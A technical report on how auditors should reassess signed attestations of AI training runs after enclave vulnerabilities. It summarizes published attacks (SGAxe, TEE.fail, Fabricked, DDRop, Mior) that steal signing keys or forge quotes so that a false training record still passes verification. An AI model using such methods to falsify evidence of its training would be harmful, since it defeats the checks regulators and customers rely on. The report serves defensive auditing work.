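# Old training attestations after an enclave vulnerability: revocation, TCB recovery and re-verification

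## What a training attestation claims and what it rests on

A training attestation is a signed statement about how an AI model was trained. It ties a file of model weights to the code, data and settings that produced them, and it is signed with a key held inside a processor, where the developer cannot reach it. Regulations such as the EU's AI Act set requirements on training procedures and on the origin of data, as Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) note in *PAL\*M*, their framework for producing such attestations. A developer with confidential data cannot meet those requirements by showing the data to every regulator or customer who asks, so an attestation is meant to let the developer account for the training without disclosing the data.

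Training a language model means running a program that reads batches of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, after each batch. The result is a very large file of weights, and an outsider cannot tell from this file alone which texts were used or whether someone edited the weights afterwards. Evidence of how the model was trained has to come from the run itself, and from a part of the machine that the developer cannot secretly alter.

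An enclave is meant to isolate code and data from everything else on the computer, including the operating system and the administrators. Intel's SGX does this for a single process. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do it for an entire virtual machine, which suits training better because standard software runs inside without a rewrite. "Enclave" here means either kind. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), which describes using an enclave to test a Google model on a secret benchmark, explains that the company running the computer would have to collude with the chipmaker to get around the protection. That holds as long as the chip works as designed.

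### From measured software to the vendor's root

Intel TDX's attestation chain matters most for what follows. When the host starts a virtual machine, the TDX module, Intel software that guards the boundary between the two, measures the machine by hashing its initial contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of a file changes, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Other registers collect hashes of the kernel and of whatever the operating system and the workload measure later.

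A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore want as many layers as possible to be built reproducibly from public source, so that anyone who repeats the build gets the same file and so the same hash. The processor's microcode and security firmware are closed, so the auditor has to trust the vendor about them.

The software inside the enclave then requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing to go into it. Intel (2023) sets out the next steps in the documentation of its quote libraries. The TDX module combines those bytes with the measurements, and the processor adds a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key in the hardware. Only a genuine SGX enclave on the same machine can check that code, so the report is still worthless to anyone elsewhere. One such enclave, the quoting enclave,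 checks it and signs the report with a private key, the attestation key. The result is a quote, which anyone can verify from afar. (The step may change: Intel now lists a specification, dated February 2026, for a quoting extension of the TDX module.)

Anyone can generate a private key, and the quoting enclave generated its attestation key itself, so a second Intel enclave on the host certifies that key. This second enclave derives the machine's certification key, which Intel calls the PCK, and uses it to sign a statement containing a hash of the public attestation key. The certification key is specific to one processor or platform at one patch level, so a different patch level gives a different key.

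Intel in turn vouches for the certification key with a certificate. Its certification service supplies that certificate and those of the issuers above it, which are an intermediate authority (named Processor CA or Platform CA) and the SGX Root CA. Intel knows which machines to certify because their owners register them, as Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide requires at a server's first boot. The registration includes a manifest of the server's processors and the platform's shared keys in encrypted form. The chain ends at the root certificate, so an auditor who does not trust Intel's root has no reason to trust the quote.

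### What an auditor checks a quote against

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that has to work for these guarantees to hold. "Trusted" means that the auditor depends on these parts, not that they are reliable, and if one fails, the guarantee can fail too. Intel (2024) counts only the components of its own platform. Trask and colleagues also count the firmware, kernel and application inside the enclave. Their definition is better for a training run because a backdoor in the training script can do as much damage as one in the processor. The GPU that does most of the arithmetic also belongs in the TCB.

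Components of the TCB have a security version number (SVN). Intel raises it whenever a release contains a security-relevant change, but need not raise it for a release that only adds features. The quote contains the SVNs of the TDX components, and the PCK certificate contains those of the processor and of the enclave that derives the certification key. Because that key depends on the patch level, a machine that works as designed cannot attest to a higher patch level than it has.

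To verify a quote, the auditor needs verification collateral: the root certificate, the certificate revocation lists, and Intel's signed tables of expected version numbers. Intel's verification library follows the certificates up to the root and checks them against the revocation lists. It then checks that the certification key certified the attestation key, that the quoting enclave is genuine, and that the signature on the quote is valid. Finally, it compares the version numbers with the tables.

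Intel leaves it to the auditor to establish whether the enclave ran the right software, because the library does not check this. The auditor must compare the measurements with expected values, confirm that the debug settings were off, and inspect the 64 bytes of report data. A quote can pass every automatic check even if it comes from a virtual machine running the wrong training script.

The collateral also expires. Intel currently sets its lifetime at 30 days from download, after which the auditor has to fetch a fresh copy. Because the vendor keeps replacing the tables and lists used to check a quote, a quote that passed in April may fail in October even though the quote itself has not changed.

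### What goes into the quote

The report data links the chain described so far to training. Software inside the enclave can place a commitment in it. A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Anyone who later receives the data can hash it again and check whether the result matches.

Training attestation predates today's large models. In *GOAT* (2020), an SGX enclave spot-checked training on an ordinary GPU and, if it found no violation, signed a hash covering the final weights and the training data. *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) put hashes of a trained model file and its log into a virtual machine's quote, so that someone could later examine whether the model had been created fairly. *Laminator* (2024) ran the training inside an SGX enclave, using only the CPU, and called the result a proof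 of training.

PAL\*M brings this to TDX machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. For a proof of training, its software hashes the training data, the configuration (learning rate and similar settings), the model architecture, the tokenizer that cuts text into units, and the finished weights. It adds a token in which the GPU attests to its own firmware and configuration, because the host's owner could otherwise assign an unprotected GPU to the job. The software puts all of this into the report data, along with the name of the operation and a challenge from whoever requested the attestation.

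The list of hashes is too long for the quote's data field. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft from the internet's main standards body, gives the field's size as 64 bytes, which two ordinary 32-byte hashes fill, and suggests using it for a hash of a larger block of data. In practice the enclave has to hash the list and put that one value in the quote. The auditor then needs the list as well, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

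The data calls for a special kind of hash. Large training sets stay on disk, where the host's owner can tamper with them at any moment, and the training program draws records in random order. Hashing the file once at the start would miss a later substitution. A running hash over the records as they arrive would come out differently for every shuffle. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which multiplies together a value for each record:

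MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here h(b) is the number that record b hashes to, M_b is the number of times the record occurs, and the multiplication takes place in a finite field with a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same in any order, so every complete pass over the data ends in the same value. Each record goes in with its index, which exposes a host that delivers record 7 when the program asked for record 5. The value identifies which records went in but not the order in which the program drew them. An auditor who wants the order has to find it in the transcript, the fuller committed record of a run.

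Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on a collection of books in a little under seven hours. Hashing the data record by record from disk lengthened the run by 5.6 percent, but the increase was only 0.014 percent when the data was in protected memory. Producing the quote and the GPU token took about a second. The added time is therefore no great obstacle at this scale. But GPT-2 is the only model they trained from scratch, they used one GPU, and they leave proofs of training across many machines to future work.

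They also verified their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for successful attacks. They assume that the TDX module and the quoting enclave are trustworthy, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware and side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and the like. These limits are reasonable for a proof about a protocol, but they mean that the proof provides no assurance when the flaw is in the hardware.

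### Four claims under one signature

A training attestation makes four separate claims. They rest on different parts of the system, so a flaw may undermine one without affecting another.

The claim of *origin* is that these weights come from this code and this data. It has the most direct support, because the quote binds the software's measurement to hashes of the inputs and outputs, and anyone who holds the weights can hash them and compare the result with the attested hash.

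*Exclusion* is the claim that nothing else went into the training run, such as extra documents or weights edited by hand partway through. This is harder to verify because no hash can show that something is absent. The auditor has to infer it from the measured software, which must accept no other input, and from hardware that kept the host out for the entire run. Trask and colleagues describe one way this inference fails. If the enclave runs a remote-login service and nobody closed the firewall, an administrator can log in and change the code after the signed hash has been sent.

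Software faults can open the same gap without anyone logging in. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) objects that existing attestations capture only the enclave's starting state and any hashes the software inside adds. If an attacker exploits a bug in a machine-learning library to swap the weights after the enclave has hashed them, or to make other code write the output, the quote looks the same as it would have without the attack.

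A system called EVOLVE tracks which operation wrote the output. A modified compiler routes the program's memory writes, except those to its own stack, through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. It also routes indirect calls, whose targets are determined only as the program runs, through the monitor. The monitor keeps four flags, which show whether the requested operation began, whether it finished, whether every write followed the rules, and whether every indirect call did. The flags go into the report data with the input and output, and the evidence counts only if all four are set to 1.

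EVOLVE was tested on decision trees and small neural networks of at most 29 megabytes, answering single requests on a CPU, which is far less demanding than a training run. Time per request rose on average to 1.07 times the baseline for the trees and 2.13 times for the networks. Formal proofs cover the functions that perform the monitor's checks, but not the whole monitor. GPUs are the larger obstacle, because the monitor cannot detect their memory writes and their drivers need an operating-system kernel, which the present design lacks. For a large model trained today, exclusion therefore depends on nobody having exploited a fault in the training software, and the quote contains no evidence of whether anyone did.

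The *time and place* claim is that the run happened at the stated time on the stated machines. The evidence for place is fairly solid but narrow, since the certification key identifies one processor or platform but not the building it is in. The evidence for time is weak because a quote carries no trusted date.

The last claim is *secrecy*, that nobody saw the data or the weights. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown, and software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. Companies rely on this secrecy. In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, Google placed the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave, and the benchmark organisation MLCommons placed its unpublished test prompts in the same one. No field in a quote records what an outsider saw, so the auditor infers secrecy only from the design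 of the hardware and the software.

Different parties care about different claims. A publisher who suspects that a model was trained on its books wants the claims about origin and exclusion. A hospital that shared patient records for training cares most about secrecy, and may not care much about which machine did the training.

### An invented run

This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer trains a language model with 7 billion parameters from 1 March to 9 April 2026, on Intel TDX hosts with attested GPUs. The run lasts 40 days. Every 57.6 minutes the software commits to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of training, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. After the run, the developer publishes a training attestation, which contains the commitments and the quotes that cover them. An auditor checks it in April against fresh collateral, and everything passes.

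The example assumes more than Chantasantitam and colleagues have demonstrated. Its model is more than fifty times the size of the one they trained, and training it takes many machines, where they used one. The example also assumes that each host can attest to its own share of the work, an extension they sketch but have not built.

Then, some time after 9 April, someone discloses a flaw in the hardware or software that the attestation relies on. Intel (2026), for example, disclosed a medium-severity flaw in its TDX quote verification library on 11 August. By the time of such a disclosure, the model is in use and the machines are running other jobs. The quotes are the same bytes that passed in April, and their signatures still match. What does the attestation still show?

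## Finding out what the flaw took away

The auditor first sorts the disclosure by what an attacker could gain from the flaw. A disclosure usually includes a CVE number (its entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), a one- or two-sentence description, and a severity score out of ten. The score is a poor guide here because its formula rates a flaw as less severe if the attacker needs administrator rights on the server, which an ordinary intruder would have to gain first. Anyone who doubts a training attestation suspects the developer or the server operator, who had those rights all along. For example, StackWarp, an AMD flaw that became public in January 2026, let a host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine, but AMD scored it 4.6, or "medium", according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

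An old attestation can be unreliable because someone interfered with the run while it was going on, or because someone can forge an attestation for it now. A thief who steals a key in June cannot change the weights of a run that ended in April, but can sign a quote that describes a training run in March, because a quote carries no trusted date. The suspicious publisher could then face two attestations for the same model, one that lists its books and one that leaves them out, and both would pass.

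### A key leaves one machine

Whoever holds a machine's attestation key can sign quotes on any computer, with whatever measurements and report data they like. A stolen certification key is worse, because its holder can certify new attestation keys. All four claims fail for anything that depends on that machine's signature. The weights may have come from other code or data, and the work may have run on another machine. A hospital that checked the quote before sending patient records may have sent them to an ordinary server. Other machines have their own keys, so their quotes are as trustworthy as before.

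If the key was stolen after the run, the run itself happened as attested. But the auditor still has to tell the run's quotes from any the thief forged later, and can't do that from the signatures.

In 2020, Van Schaik, Kwong, Genkin and colleagues reported in *SGAxe* that they had taken the attestation key from Intel's own quoting enclave on an SGX machine with every available update. With that key, a simulator that offered no protection could pass Intel's whole attestation process. The attack required control of the operating system but no access to the hardware. The researchers had told Intel about the underlying leak in October 2019, and Intel promised new microcode, the low-level program inside the processor, for 9 June 2020. For about eight months, a machine could therefore be fully updated and still open to the attack, and for the first three the public did not know about the leak.

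EPID, the signing scheme Intel used at the time, could have spread the damage much further. It put processors into groups of millions. In its anonymous mode, a verifier could not tell which member had signed, so one stolen key would have been enough to forge attestations for the entire group, though the default recommendation was against using that mode. Today's certification keys each belong to a single processor or platform, so a stolen key can be used to forge attestations only for that processor or platform.

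SGAxe relied on a leak that Intel could patch. In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted keys in two successive attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, by attaching a small device called an interposer to the server's memory. WireTap produced SGX quotes that looked like a genuine enclave's, using equipment that Keysight (2025) prices at about $1,000. It worked on third-generation Intel Xeon servers, which use the older DDR4 memory.

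*TEE.fail* did the same on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted a certification key from an Intel machine whose status was UpToDate, meaning it met all of Intel's current version requirements. They could then sign SGX and TDX reports for enclaves that did not exist. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000. Intel's notice on the attack, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the platforms concerned as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, the generations that offer TDX.

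The GPU's own attestation did not help. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads with no protection while every check passed. This matters for attestations like PAL\*M's, which carry a token from the GPU inside the report data, because anyone who can sign arbitrary report data can include another machine's token.

In the hypothetical run, one stolen certification key would discredit the quotes of one host. If the key was stolen before the run ended, that host could have been running outside any enclave and contributing arbitrary changes to the shared weights, because machines that train a model together combine their proposed changes after each batch. The claim about place would then fail only for that host, but the claim about exclusion would fail for the whole model.

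### The chip signs a false measurement

Other flaws leave the key inside the chip but corrupt what the chip signs. The host starts one program, and the processor issues a valid report that describes another. Such a flaw affects every machine with a vulnerable processor model until its owner installs the fix, and an attacker doesn't need to extract a key from each machine. The claims about origin and exclusion fail, and so does the claim about secrecy for anyone who released data because the report looked right. The claim about place partly holds, because the signature still identifies the machine that produced the report, but the training may have happened elsewhere.

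A forger can do this as easily after the run as during it, and needs only a working machine that is still vulnerable. A server deliberately kept on old firmware would do, although once the vendor has raised the version numbers, its reports show the old one.

The clearest case is the attack in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), which forged attestation reports on AMD SEV-SNP and could also freely read and write a victim's memory. It runs entirely in software and needs no physical access to the machine. It does require control of the start-up firmware and the hypervisor (the host program that runs virtual machines), but AMD tells customers to trust neither. The attack succeeded every time on Zen 5, AMD's latest server generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, and AMD has issued patches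 for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2026. An AMD run with the same dates as the invented run would have fallen almost entirely in the months when AMD knew about the flaw and its customers did not.

The vendor's description can mislead an auditor. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510), *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, gives a score of 5.9 and describes a possible loss of integrity. The components of the score record no loss of confidentiality. Yet Schlüter and colleagues could read a victim's memory, and they switched on debugging in a virtual machine that was already running. An auditor who worked from the bulletin alone would tell the hospital that its records had stayed secret. The research paper is worth reading too, even when the bulletin seems clear.

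The fix for Fabricked does not rule out similar attacks on AMD chips. In November 2026 a team at ETH Zurich, including some of the same researchers, published *Mior* (2026), which describes another software-only attack. Much like Fabricked, it lets a host read and modify a protected machine's memory, or obtain valid reports for the wrong software. The team says the flaw is unrelated to the Fabricked fix, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Reading and writing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts on a single Zen 5 chip. The researchers suspect that Zen 3 and Zen 4 are also vulnerable but have not tested them. AMD dates its own firmware fix to 12 August and planned to give server makers theirs in December. An auditor who had ruled out Fabricked for an AMD run in the spring therefore had to reassess that run in the autumn.

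On Intel hardware, forging a measurement has so far required physical access to the server. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started their own virtual machine and got TDX to report the launch measurement of a legitimate one. A backdoored virtual machine could pass remote attestation the same way. The parts for their interposer cost $159, excluding assembly and research. They disclosed the attack in September 2026, five months after the invented run ended, and it works on the kind of hardware that run used.

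An auditor sometimes learns from a bulletin only what a flaw might allow. AMD (2026) announced in May that one flaw in its EPYC server processors might let an administrator run code in the security processor, which signs AMD's attestation reports. If the attack is practical, no field in a report from an unpatched machine deserves much confidence. Until somebody tests the attack, it is safer to put the flaw in this class.

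### The host changes a running enclave

A quote can also be accurate when signed but become useless later, if the host alters the program or its data in memory after the processor has measured the software. Exclusion then fails, because the host can add documents or edit weights during the run. Origin can fail too, because the software inside the enclave reports the hashes of the data and weights, and a host that controls this software can make it report any hashes. This may have happened in any run on a vulnerable machine, and the quote would not show it.

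It also allows false attestations afterwards, which is easy to overlook because the measurement is correct. Somebody can start the approved training program on an unpatched machine today, alter it, and have it request a quote over the hashes of a run that never took place. The auditor would find the expected measurement and a genuine signature.

Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany used StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, to run code at the highest privilege level inside a protected virtual machine and to recover a private key from one. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, some months before the flaw became public, so most of the exposed training runs are older ones.

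TDX had a comparable flaw. In mid-2025 Google and Intel examined version 1.5 of the TDX module, which had gained 34,862 lines of code to support features such as moving a running virtual machine between servers. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) report one vulnerability that let a host fully compromise a virtual machine and four that leaked the module's confidential memory. The newest production release at the time contained them. Intel had fixed all five in new versions of the module by the time the report came out in February 2026. The review did not cover the quoting enclave or leaks of memory-access patterns, so TDX may have had other vulnerabilities.

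For the invented run, the answer depends on which version of the module the hosts were using on 1 March. The auditor can look this up in the quotes, which contain the module's security version. The operator of a host still on a mid-2025 release could have taken over its virtual machines at any time during the 40 days, when the flaw was already public. Swidowski and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws among Google's confidential-computing customers. That finding is reassuring for a run on Google's cloud, but it doesn't apply to a developer who owns the hosts.

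The AMD microcode flaw of early 2025, CVE-2024-56161, affects a deeper layer than either of those flaws. Processors check a signature before they accept new microcode, and AMD's check used an insecure hash function, according to a Google bulletin reported by The Hacker News (2025). An attacker could therefore load microcode that AMD had never issued. AMD scored the flaw 7.2, or "high", and acknowledged that malicious microcode could cause a protected virtual machine to lose both confidentiality and integrity. Ubuntu's entry, *CVE-2024-56161*, groups the flaw with a second CVE under the name EntrySign and lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected.

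Microcode is below every other layer an enclave depends on, so the auditor has to treat origin, exclusion and secrecy as open questions for any unpatched AMD host. AMD released some of the firmware in January 2025 and scheduled other parts for April. Google withheld the technical details for a further month to give customers time to install the fixes. The complete repair needs a new BIOS (the start-up firmware) from each server's maker, and some owners install these more slowly than others.

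DDRop also exposes running enclaves. De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plain text, and restored the original state. The victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), these results hold only in TDX's default memory-protection mode, logical integrity. The stronger, optional mode would have prevented them but not the forged launch measurement, so having chosen it supports a developer's claim of secrecy but little else.

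### Data leaks and nothing more

If a flaw only lets an attacker read data, the training still ran as attested and the attacker cannot sign anything new. The secrecy claim no longer holds, but the other three do. The flaw therefore harms the hospital, which cared most about secrecy, but not the publisher, who cares about origin.

Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, is an example. *SKYFALL*, the paper by its discoverers at ETH Zurich and Google, describes how a host can recover the state of a protected virtual machine from inside an AMD processor. The researchers did not alter a machine or forge a report. The four lesser flaws in the TDX module were also leaks, as was TEE.fail's result on AMD hardware. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a virtual machine on AMD, but on Intel they extracted the key used to vouch for the platform.

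The auditor still has to ask what leaked, because the leaked data may include keys. SGAxe used leaked keys to forge attestations. Skyfall's discoverers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, The Hacker News reports, although they had modified the machine to make the key easier to capture. In a training run, a disk key may protect the checkpoints. A host with that key could decrypt a checkpoint, edit it, encrypt it again and let the run load the result. In 2020, van Schaik and colleagues similarly read, changed and resealed data in SGX's encrypted storage, and the enclave went on working with the altered data.

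Commitments limit this damage. If the software hashes each checkpoint when saving it, keeps the hash inside the enclave, and checks the file against that hash when loading it, an edited checkpoint will fail the check. A leaked disk key therefore compromises only secrecy if the run includes this check, but may also compromise exclusion if it doesn't.

The keys that programs generate for themselves should be examined just as closely. Training software might create a signing key at start-up, put the public half in the quote, and sign each later checkpoint with the private half, so that each checkpoint doesn't need its own quote. If the private half leaks, whoever has it can sign a different history for the same run, even if the platform's own keys are safe.

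### Faults at the vendor and at the auditor

The vendor's own signing keys sit above those of individual machines in the attestation chain. Nobody appears to have documented a leak of the keys at the top of Intel's or AMD's chains, so what follows is reasoning rather than history. A thief with Intel's root key, or the key of an authority just below it, could certify processors that never existed. The thief could then forge all four claims in any attestation under the stolen key, and could date the forgery before the theft. Finished runs would not change, just as they don't when one machine's key leaks, but no quote under the stolen key could show by itself that it came from one of those runs.

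A leak of the key that signs firmware or microcode would do a different kind of harm, because its holder could put false firmware on real machines and interfere with runs in progress. The nearest documented case is the AMD microcode flaw, where processors accepted attackers' microcode as if it had been signed with AMD's key, which the attackers did not have.

A fault in the verifier's software puts the auditor's verdict in doubt but doesn't affect the machine, the run or its quotes. Intel disclosed a fault of this kind in its TDX quote verification library in August 2026. The auditor installs the corrected library and checks the stored quotes again, which is quick if somebody kept the quotes and the collateral from that time. The faulty version may have accepted a false quote, but the second check should catch it.

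### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

A threat model defines which attackers a product is meant to withstand. Intel and AMD exclude people with access to the hardware from theirs. When TEE.fail appeared, Intel said it stood by its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both vendors repeated this position on DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

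The position follows from a design decision. SGX on personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes of memory and could detect altered or outdated contents. Servers needed up to a terabyte, and Chuang and colleagues explain that the server designs gave up this detection to protect that much memory. A server's processor can decrypt what it reads from memory but cannot tell whether the contents are current. To make up for this, the vendors assume that the data centre's operator keeps strangers away from the racks. Their position is a fair account of what the hardware can do.

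The researchers reply that customers buy the hardware for a different purpose. Chuang and colleagues point out that many users deploy enclaves because they do not want to trust the operator, and that some blockchain networks admit any machine in the world with a passing attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. DDRop requires one brief visit to the machine, after which the attacker does everything in software. They list technicians, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion as possible ways to get that access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system.

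For training attestations, the researchers have the better argument whenever the developer owns the machines. The auditor doesn't take the developer's word, and the developer has physical access to the hardware for as long as it wants. After TEE.fail, a soldering iron and under $1,000 of used equipment are enough to get around the protection, whereas Trask and colleagues assumed that the developer would need the chipmaker's help. The vendors' assumption is more reasonable if the developer rents its machines from a large cloud company, because it would then need an accomplice on the cloud company's staff.

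If a vendor calls a flaw out of scope, it may never fix it, and without a fix the auditor has no higher version number to separate safe machines from unsafe ones. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, according to Chuang and colleagues, who expect such attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. A host with an interposer can therefore still have the status UpToDate. Intel can revoke a stolen key if it learns of the theft, but this deals only with that key.

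Some attacks that vendors call "out of scope" still get fixes, so it is worth checking for one. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the security processor that the company considers outside its threat model, but AMD began releasing mitigations for it in December 2025.

Without a fix, the remaining evidence is about who could reach the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects now verify that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only listed processors in locations they consider secure. An auditor can do the same for an old run, because the certification key identifies the processor or platform and the data-centre operator can confirm where it was. However, the auditor must then partly trust the operator, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

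### The cases against the four claims

In the table, "lost" means an operator with the access shown could have made the claim false while the quote still passed. "Signer only" means the quote still identifies the machine that signed it, but the training may have happened elsewhere. The rows for pure leaks assume nobody obtained a key the run relied on.

| Case and hardware | Access needed | Origin | Exclusion | Time and place | Secrecy | False attestations afterwards |
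|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGAxe (2020), Intel SGX | Software | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Yes, on any computer |
| Microcode-signature flaw (2025), AMD | Software | Lost | Lost | Signer only | Lost | Yes, on an unpatched machine |
| WireTap (2025), Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Yes, on any computer |
| TEE.fail (2025), Intel SGX and TDX | Physical | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Yes, on any computer |
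| TEE.fail (2025), AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Stands | Stands | Stands | Lost | No |
| StackWarp (2026), AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Lost | Lost | Signer only | Lost | Yes, on an unpatched machine |
| TDX 1.5 review (2026), the takeover flaw | Software | Lost | Lost | Signer only | Lost | Yes, on an unpatched machine |
| TDX 1.5 review (2026), the four leaks | Software | Stands | Stands | Stands | In doubt | No |
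| Fabricked (2026), AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Lost | Lost | Signer only | Lost | Yes, on an unpatched machine |
| DDRop (2026), Intel TDX in default mode | Physical | Lost | Lost | Signer only | Lost | Yes, on a machine with the device |
| Mior (2026), AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Lost | Lost | Signer only | Lost | Yes, on an unpatched machine |
| Skyfall (2026), AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Stands | Stands | Stands | Lost | No |

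## How security-version increases mark unpatched machines

Most of the software flaws described so far work only on a machine that lacks the fix, so the auditor has to find out which fixes the hosts of an old run had. The evidence is in the version numbers in the quote and its certificate. Intel raises those numbers after a flaw through a procedure it calls TCB recovery, or TCB-R. Intel designed it for services that must decide whether to trust a machine today, and some of the rules give odd results for a run that ended months ago.

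### From a fix to a status

A TCB recovery starts with a fix, such as new microcode or a new release of the TDX module, which can arrive well before the rest of the recovery. For one flaw in its Xeon 6 processors, Intel released microcode and said it would plan the TCB recovery after public disclosure. Until the recovery takes place, attestation gives the same result whether or not a machine's owner has installed the fix.

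The higher SVN that comes with a security fix also prevents rollback. Scott_R_Intel explains in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice on Intel's customer forum, that before loading microcode, a processor compares the microcode's SVN with its current SVN and rejects the microcode if its SVN is lower.

The owner then has to install the fix. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the steps required for each supported processor and flaw. If the host's software supports it, the owner can replace the TDX module while virtual machines keep running. Otherwise, the owner has to restart the host. Some microcode counts towards attestation only if the BIOS loads it at start-up, so the owner has to wait for a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer. A developer in the middle of a 40-day run may well put off a restart, which is one innocent reason for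 old version numbers in a training attestation.

If the fix changes firmware other than the TDX module, the owner must also register the machine with Intel again and fetch a new certificate for the machine's certification key. Intel publishes these certificates together with new tables of version numbers for its processor families. The tables include a counter that Intel raises at every recovery. TCB-R 17 belongs to the February 2024 updates and TCB-R 21 to the February 2026 updates, which roughly matches Intel's aim of two recoveries a year.

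Finally, the auditor's verification library matches the machine to a row of the table. A row, or TCB level, consists of a minimum SVN for every component, a date and a status, and the rows run from the newest level to the oldest. In outline, the rule is:

status = the status in the first row r for which s_i ≥ r_i for every component i

Here s_i is the machine's SVN for component i, and r_i is the minimum in that row. A single component below its minimum puts the machine in a lower row. On fourth-generation Xeon servers, for example, TCB-R 20 covered both microcode that the BIOS has to load and version 1.5.16 of the TDX module, so a machine that received only the module update did not reach the new level.

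Intel's tables sometimes contain errors. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel reports that the May 2025 tables required a BIOS update for some processors when microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel planned the first corrections for 8 August, so for nearly three months a machine with the fix could get a worse status than it should have. The corrected tables still belonged to TCB-R 19, so the counter alone does not identify a table. An auditor needs a copy of the table itself to reconstruct an old verdict.

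### What each status means

Intel defines most of the statuses, but not Revoked, in the documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service. *TCB status*, a guide to a third-party verification library, uses Revoked for platforms whose signing keys have leaked and which Intel has explicitly invalidated.

| Status | Condition of the machine | Open question for an old run |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | It has the latest firmware and software, and no known advisory applies | Did it have a flaw that nobody had yet published? |
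| SWHardeningNeeded | It has the latest fixes, but only changes to the software inside the enclave can close a remaining flaw | Did the training software include those changes? |
| ConfigurationNeeded | It has the latest fixes, but the owner must change a hardware setting to close a remaining flaw | How had the owner configured the host? |
| OutOfDate | It lacks a fix from the latest recovery in the tables | Did anyone use the flaw during the run? |
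| Revoked | Intel has invalidated its keys | Did the quote exist before the keys leaked? |

Two more statuses combine these. One means that a machine needs both a new setting and new software, and the other means that it is out of date and needs a new setting.

The setting behind ConfigurationNeeded is often hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one processor core and has made several leaks possible. For SWHardeningNeeded, Intel acknowledges that a verifier cannot tell from its collateral whether the enclave has the necessary software changes. A service that checks thousands of strangers' machines can do little about that, but the developer of a training run can give an auditor the source code. The auditor can then rebuild the enclave, compare its hash with the one in the quote, and look for the changes in the code, even a year later.

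An UpToDate result covers only flaws that Intel has published and fixed. It does not cover physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

Intel tells its customers that the table can supply, alongside the status, the numbers of the advisories that explain it. An auditor can use these numbers to tolerate a flaw that only crashes a machine and reject one that lets the host take over a virtual machine. But the list has not always been complete. In versions 1.14 to 1.23 of the library, a fault that Intel disclosed in August 2026 could leave out security-relevant details. It appears to be the fault Intel had already described in its notes on TCB-R 18 and 20, where the missing items were advisories about the TDX module. Intel says in those notes that the status and date remained accurate, so only an auditor who screened quotes by advisory number needs to repeat the check.

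### Why old firmware cannot sign as new

An operator who wanted to keep a vulnerable machine in use might try to report a higher version number than the machine has. Intel prevents this through the certification key. When an owner registers a multi-processor server, Intel stores the platform's root keys and later derives the public half of each certification key from them. The server derives the private half itself, using its own SVNs as an input. Intel issues a separate certificate for each TCB level. If the operator presents the certificate for level 6 while the machine is at level 5, the signature does not match, because the machine cannot produce the private key for level 6.

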